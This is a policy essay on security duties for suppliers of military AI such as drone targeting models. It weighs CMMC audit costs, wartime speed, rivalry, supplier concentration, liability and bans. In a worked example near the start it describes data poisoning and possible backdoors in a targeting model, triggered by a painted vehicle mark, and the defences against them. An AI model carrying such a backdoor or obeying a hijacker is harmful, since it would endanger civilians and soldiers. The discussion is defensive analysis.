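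**Training.** The developer buys 20,000 labelled images from a contractor, records their origin, and has different people relabel a random sample of 500. If 200 of the images are falsely labelled, the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, but if only 20 are, the chance is about 40 percent. So the developer also searches the finished model for backdoors, which is practical for such a small network, and keeps a trusted earlier version.

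The integrator would have to check the developer's signature, build the drone's software on two separate computers, and put the stop circuit on a separate chip. It would also have to give each drone its own key, so that an enemy who captures one drone can't use it to command the others.

An independent team attacks the drone for several weeks. The team gets a copy of the model's weights, because the enemy will probably have one too. The operator then approves the model for particular conditions, such as open farmland in summer, and the approval lapses when the conditions or the weights change.

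**Deployment and updates.** Two of three officers must sign each update. Ten drones receive it first and fly 20 missions each with their weapons disabled. Those 200 flights have an 87 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one flight in 100, but only an 18 percent chance of revealing one that occurs in one flight in 1,000. The update then goes to 100 drones, and then to the rest. The operator divides the fleet into 20 groups of 50, each with its own stop key.

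In an example incident, three drones fail to recognise vehicles with the same painted mark. The operator orders every drone that uses the model to hold fire, saves the logs, and informs the developer and other users within 24 hours. The developer looks for the mark in the training data. If it finds a backdoor, the operator returns to the earlier trusted version, signed again under a new version number so that the drones accept it. If the enemy has instead found a pattern that fools the model, the earlier version may have the same weakness, so the developer has to retrain the model.

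**At retirement**, the operator cancels the keys, wipes the memory, and accounts for every drone, including those it lost. It removes the targeting model before passing any drone to a police force. The developer keeps one sealed copy of the weights and the training records, because an investigator may need them years later to determine whether a malfunction or an attack caused a strike on the wrong target.

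## Would strict obligations cost more than they protect?

For most of the Pentagon's suppliers, strict security obligations would probably cost more than they protect. A company that machines truck brackets can't cause mass deaths by losing its files, and a strict duty could cost it more than any likely breach. But a single breach at a company that trains a targeting model or signs updates for a drone fleet could kill hundreds of people.

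Much of the evidence on costs comes from the dispute over CMMC, a programme that protects government information on contractors' networks. The Pentagon suspended the programme's outside audits in July 2026. Securing a military AI system would also require searching it for backdoors and testing it against attacks, so the CMMC figures are only a rough guide to the cost.

### The $593,800 estimate

The most widely quoted figure comes from the US Small Business Administration (SBA). On the day of the suspension, SBA (2026) estimated that the total cost of compliance "can reach" about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside audit and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself.

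SBA called the estimate its own analysis and gave no method, sample or breakdown. In March, the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) had invited small companies to a roundtable to report what certification had cost them, but SBA didn't say in its announcement whether it used their answers in the estimate. Overwatch Tools' *Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (2026), an article by a company that sells compliance packages, points out that both figures are upper limits on total spending. An auditor's fee is only part of the larger figure.

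The audit route costs at most about $205,000 more than self-assessment, according to SBA's own numbers. Estimates for the assessment alone are lower. The Pentagon's 2021 estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment, according to GAO. PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, estimates $30,000 to $50,000 for an outside assessment. MeriTalk reports that Lyndon Lattie's five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the audit and any repairs. ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC* gives a starting price of $22,500 for one vendor's compliance service.

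Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the later phases of CMMC could cost small and medium-sized companies more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. As a rough check, spreading that over the 100,000 companies she mentioned gives $70,000 a year each, or $210,000 over the three years a certificate lasts. That average would be about a third of SBA's ceiling and close to Lattie's quote, but the match may be a coincidence, since nobody has published the method behind the $7 billion either.

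In response to critics, the Cyber AB (2026), which accredits CMMC's auditors, told the Pentagon that the largest expense is meeting the 110 security requirements, which contractors must do with or without an audit. This is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If many companies have neglected the requirements and an audit would force them to catch up, the audit does cause that spending, although that is also the part of the spending that improves security.

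Money spent on compliance also can't go towards production, which matters to an army short of ammunition. Callye Keen, who runs a small defence manufacturer, said that every year he has to choose between a new machine, a robot, another engineer and compliance, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*.

Some compliance spending does little to improve security. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the 110 requirements itself, says much of the paperwork added work without a matching reduction in risk. It also says a certified company that significantly changes its network must pay for a full new audit, which discourages improvements. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that updates its model every month would have to undergo constant audits or stop updating. The Cyber AB wants auditors to assess only what has changed, and an obligation for AI would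 need to include that limit from the start.

It also proposes replacing the government's background investigations of auditors, which take several months, with commercial checks. This is a poor fit for AI weapons, because an auditor who visits many suppliers learns the weaknesses of all of them and would be a valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service.

### Security work takes time

The Pentagon's "AI-first" memo of January 2026 told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. It set a target of giving the department access to new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, applied similar reasoning to CMMC, saying that companies can't build fast enough if they are "drowning in peacetime paperwork" (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity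 Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

In a war, security tests can lead to more deaths than they prevent, because they delay systems that save lives. Suppose a system that shoots down drones would save 20 soldiers a month, and security tests delay it by two months. Then 40 soldiers die whom the system would have saved. If a hijack would kill 1,000 people, the tests save more lives than the delay loses only if they lower the chance of a hijack by more than 4 percentage points. A few weeks of testing could easily achieve that for a system that still uses its factory passwords, but probably not for one that has already passed several rounds of tests. In peacetime a delay leads to few deaths or none, so even much smaller reductions in risk are worth waiting for.

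This is a case for an emergency exception that lets a senior official release one system early, for a fixed period, while testing continues. But the exception has to be limited to actual fighting or a specific urgent need, because a department that always acts as if it were at war would otherwise use it all the time. The waiver board is also a reason to put the most important duties into statute, where the board can't remove them.

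Skipping security work can also cause delays, which should be weighed against the months lost to testing. The Navy's drone boat accidents led the Pentagon to pause a contract, and OpenAI had to shut down its research model after the Hugging Face break-in.

Much of the expected delay under CMMC came from companies waiting for auditors. The Cyber AB lists over 110 approved audit firms with more than 1,100 certified assessors. Officials spoke of about 100 assessors for more than 100,000 companies, but they seem to have been counting firms. Even 1,100 assessors are too few to meet demand. CMMC requires at least three per audit, which makes about 370 teams. If each team finished an audit every two weeks, they would complete roughly 9,500 a year. PreVeil estimates that about 80,000 companies need an audit, and auditing them all every three years would take nearly 27,000 audits a year.

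CMMC was due to phase in over three years, which would have left some time to train more people. An obligation that covered only suppliers of military-grade AI would need far fewer audits, but the auditors would have to understand machine learning.

### If a rival doesn't bother

A state that secures its systems carefully may fall behind one that doesn't. The usual reply is that a state can also lose its lead if its technology is stolen. Derek Kernus, Aethon's chief executive, told ExecutiveBiz that unsecured contractor systems let adversaries study new technology, copy it and then move faster than the United States. He sells security to contractors, so he has a financial interest in saying this, but the argument doesn't depend on his word.

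Suppose a country is 12 months ahead of its rival, and strict security would slow it by two months. Without the security, there is a probability p that the rival steals the weights and cuts the lead to one month. The expected lead is then

12 − 11p months.

If strict security stopped theft completely, the lead would be 10 months, so security would preserve more of the lead whenever p, the chance of theft without it, is above 18 percent. If security only halved the chance of theft, the threshold would be 31 percent. The second case is more realistic, because RAND doubts that companies can keep out the most capable states at all. For a leading model that a foreign intelligence service badly wants, a 31 percent chance of theft over a year or two doesn't seem high, though nobody has measured the chance.

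The example overstates what a thief gains. Stolen weights don't include factories, trained crews or the sensor data that a targeting model needs. Securing the weights also doesn't prevent distillation or the use of open-weight models. A state that is behind has less worth stealing, so the rivalry argument against security is stronger for that state.

Sabotage changes the comparison, because it can hurt any state that depends on AI, whether that state is ahead of its rivals or behind them. If a country fields 10,000 drones quickly and its enemy has a backdoor in all of them, the extra drones are a liability.

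The rivalry objection is also weaker against security obligations than against arms control. A state that gives up a weapon loses out if its rival cheats, but securing its own AI systems protects it whatever its rival does. States may even want their rivals' systems to be secure, since a hijacked Russian or Chinese system could start a war with the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the new locks on American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar.

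### Do audits prevent breaches?

This is the hardest objection to answer because there appears to be no public study of whether CMMC certificates reduce breaches. The Cyber AB says certification works and self-assessment has failed, but gives no breach figures. Only about 2,000 contractors have obtained the relevant certificate since early 2025, and many victims of espionage never learn of it.

The case against self-assessment is better supported. CMMC exists because the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently carrying out requirements already in their contracts. The Cyber AB's own self-assessments were also less rigorous than the practice audit and the government audit that followed. The Cyber AB blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report faults to their bosses are in effect reporting their own poor work.

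An audit can fail for a similar reason if the company chooses and pays the auditor, as it does under CMMC. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the normal system, the factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. A similar arrangement for AI audits would cost little more than the present one.

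Inspections can also reduce harm directly. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared randomly inspected Californian workplaces with similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection. Security inspections may not have the same effect, because hackers look for ways around new protections.

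The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies basic controls such as updates and access rights, and the government reports that organisations with those controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so the scheme may not account for the whole difference. The basic certificate also relies on a questionnaire, so the figure isn't evidence for outside audits in particular.

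Other results are less encouraging. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was voluntary and easy to get, which attracted sites that needed to look respectable. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that investing in security before a failure was associated with fewer later failures at American healthcare organisations, but less strongly when outside pressure had prompted the investment. The American retailer Target passed its payment card audit in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

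Even the Pentagon is unsure which requirements work. In July it asked industry which controls had produced "actual risk reduction" and which had mainly added cost, in questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy. The Cyber AB named multifactor login, limited access rights, monitored logs and prompt updates as the most useful controls. It also recommended affordable attack tests by outside specialists, which CMMC's standard audit doesn't include.

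Regulators could eventually use breach counts to judge whether certificates prevent ordinary theft. Suppose 2 percent of uncertified companies and 1 percent of certified ones discover a serious breach each year. Among 2,000 of each, that would be about 40 breaches against 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But if only 1 in 1,000 uncertified companies suffers a breach that could turn a fleet on civilians, and certification again halves the rate, the expected numbers are two and one, which are too small for a useful comparison. For mass harm, regulators have to rely on tests in which hired attackers try to break in.

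The evidence therefore counts against any obligation that a company can satisfy with documents alone, and against requiring results that nobody can verify, such as proof that a large language model has no backdoor. It doesn't count against requiring unique passwords or signed updates, whose effect on particular attacks is well understood.

### Fewer suppliers and more shared failures

A security obligation with a high fixed cost favours large companies. At $70,000 a year, compliance takes 7 percent of revenue at a company with $1 million in sales, but only 0.007 percent at one with $1 billion. If small suppliers leave the market, the armed forces will buy more of their equipment from the same few companies, and more of it will share the same flaws.

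Strict obligations could make a large disaster more likely if they drove some suppliers out, even if each remaining supplier became much safer. Suppose an army buys equal shares of a drone fleet from four suppliers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of sending out a disastrous update. A strict duty cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000 but drives two suppliers out. The chance of any disastrous update falls from about 40 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least half the fleet rises from about 6 in a million to 200 in a million, because each remaining supplier now provides half the fleet.

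The calculation assumes the four suppliers were independent. If all four had fine-tuned the same base model, the army would lose less by having two suppliers instead of four.

Nobody has published a count of how many companies CMMC drove out of defence work. SBA says many left or considered leaving, which lumps together two very different groups. American defence companies were also merging long before CMMC. According to a 2022 Pentagon report, the number of major aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five.

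The Cyber AB says that about 80 percent of its audit firms are small businesses and that they met the same requirements as other contractors. But their business is security, so they are a poor guide to how a machine shop would cope. The Cyber AB also admits that some applicants failed. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, described a harder case at the November hearing. Her company sends parts to specialists for work such as heat treatment. The specialists need the full engineering drawings, and if they can't meet the security rules, the supply chain may lose an already scarce skill.

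Suspending the audits may not help small companies as much as officials expect, because large contractors set their own conditions. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, an audit firm, in which only 23.3 percent of the main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin profits from certification, and companies that had given up on it may have been less likely to respond.

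Several witnesses at the hearing and The Cyber AB suggested secure online workspaces that small suppliers could share instead of building their own. This would lower the fixed cost and probably keep more companies in business. But a shared workspace would also give an attacker one place to break into instead of hundreds. For AI weapons, the Pentagon would need several workspaces and have to keep competing suppliers of the same system in different ones. Grants avoid this problem, although they cost the taxpayer more.

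### Leaving it to voluntary rules

Voluntary frameworks are cheap and easy to revise, which matters in a field where last year's defence may already have failed. They also let companies experiment before a legislature writes a bad method into law. Executive Order 14409 takes a voluntary approach to models with strong cyber capabilities.

There is some evidence that companies act without a legal order. In Redspin's survey, 78.2 percent of respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it after the suspension. Many probably did so because a large customer insisted rather than freely, and 20.3 percent had paused their spending on certification. The inspector general's 2019 finding is more worrying. The contractors had promised in writing to meet the requirements, but many didn't when nobody checked, and a purely voluntary promise is even weaker than a written one of that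 kind.

Voluntary standards seem best for measures that researchers are still developing, such as searches for backdoors in large language models. Once a measure is known to work, leaving it optional mostly benefits the companies that skip it.

### Suing after the harm

With liability, the government doesn't have to specify the right precautions in advance, because a company that expects to pay for the damage will look for them itself. According to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), this incentive is inadequate when the company can't pay for all the harm or may escape a lawsuit.

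In the earlier model of security spending, society would want a company to spend about $30.6 million to prevent a $10 billion loss. If the company has only $50 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, its own best choice is to spend about $1.2 million. Insurance could fill some of the gap, but the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its members since 2023 to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standard cyber policies.

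Victims may also have nobody to sue. Under sovereign immunity, a person can sue the US government only where it has agreed to be sued. It allows many negligence claims, but not those that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Soldiers can't sue it for injuries connected with their service.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) extended some of this protection to contractors. A Marine helicopter copilot drowned after a crash at sea, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water, and his father sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

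The last condition gives AI contractors a reason not to search their models for backdoors, because they don't have to warn anyone about backdoors they haven't found. The first condition could cause detailed security rules to weaken liability, because a supplier that follows the Pentagon's detailed security design has a better defence in court when the design fails. A rule that specifies which attacker the system must withstand, but leaves the design to the supplier, probably preserves more of the liability.

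*Boyle* doesn't protect a contractor that ignores the specifications, and it offers little help to a developer that sells a dangerous model only to civilians. But if that model were stolen and used in an attack, a victim suing the developer would still have to prove that the attack used it, which may be impossible if the thieves have altered it.

The False Claims Act works better than ordinary liability because it can be enforced before any harm occurs. The $13 million case of November 2026 began with a whistleblower, and the government alleged no breach. The settlement was the Justice Department's largest under its programme against cybersecurity fraud, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). Whistleblowers receive a share of the money, which gives employees who know about bad security a reason to report it. But the Act punishes false statements about a duty, so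 it could not be used against a company with terrible security if that company had no security obligation.

### Banning some uses

If a system is too dangerous even with strict security, a state can decide not to build it. Banning AI from launching nuclear weapons would sacrifice little military advantage, because few states seem to want that option, and it would rule out an outcome that no security test could make acceptable.

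A ban on building a capability into a weapon limits hijackers as well as the owner, but hijackers can ignore a ban on how the weapon is used. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, and they reversed the decision a week later. The reversal restrained the police, but a stranger who took control of a robot could still use anything dangerous it carried.

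Bans on capabilities are hard to verify when the capability is software. An army could change a setting so that a drone no longer waits for human approval, and a foreign inspector might never find out. Bans also leave every permitted system as vulnerable as before, so they can replace security obligations only for the systems they eliminate.

### Matching the duty to the harm

A security duty is worth its cost if

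Δp × H > C,

where C is what it costs per year, H is the harm that a breach would cause, and Δp is how far the duty lowers the yearly chance of one. For a parts maker with C = $70,000 and H = $1 million, the duty would have to lower the risk by more than 7 percentage points a year, and few such companies face that much risk to begin with. For the developer of a fleet's targeting model, with C = $10 million and H = $10 billion, a reduction of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

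By this standard, the objections about cost, speed and market concentration justify rejecting a uniform duty on 100,000 suppliers, but not a strict duty on the few whose systems could cause mass harm. Speed does justify a narrow wartime exception to that strict duty, and market concentration justifies public money for small suppliers. The rivalry objection is weaker, at least for a state that is ahead. None of these objections justifies tolerating factory passwords or unsigned updates anywhere, because both are so cheap to fix.

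Officials can't observe H or Δp, so a regulator could justify almost any burden by imagining a large enough disaster. The law should therefore sort systems into tiers by features an inspector can check, such as whether the system is armed, whether a person approves each strike, and how many machines accept updates signed with the same key. Company size shouldn't decide the tier. A five-person company that holds the update key for 1,000 armed drones belongs in the strictest tier, and if it can't afford the protection, the army should pay for it or hold the key itself.
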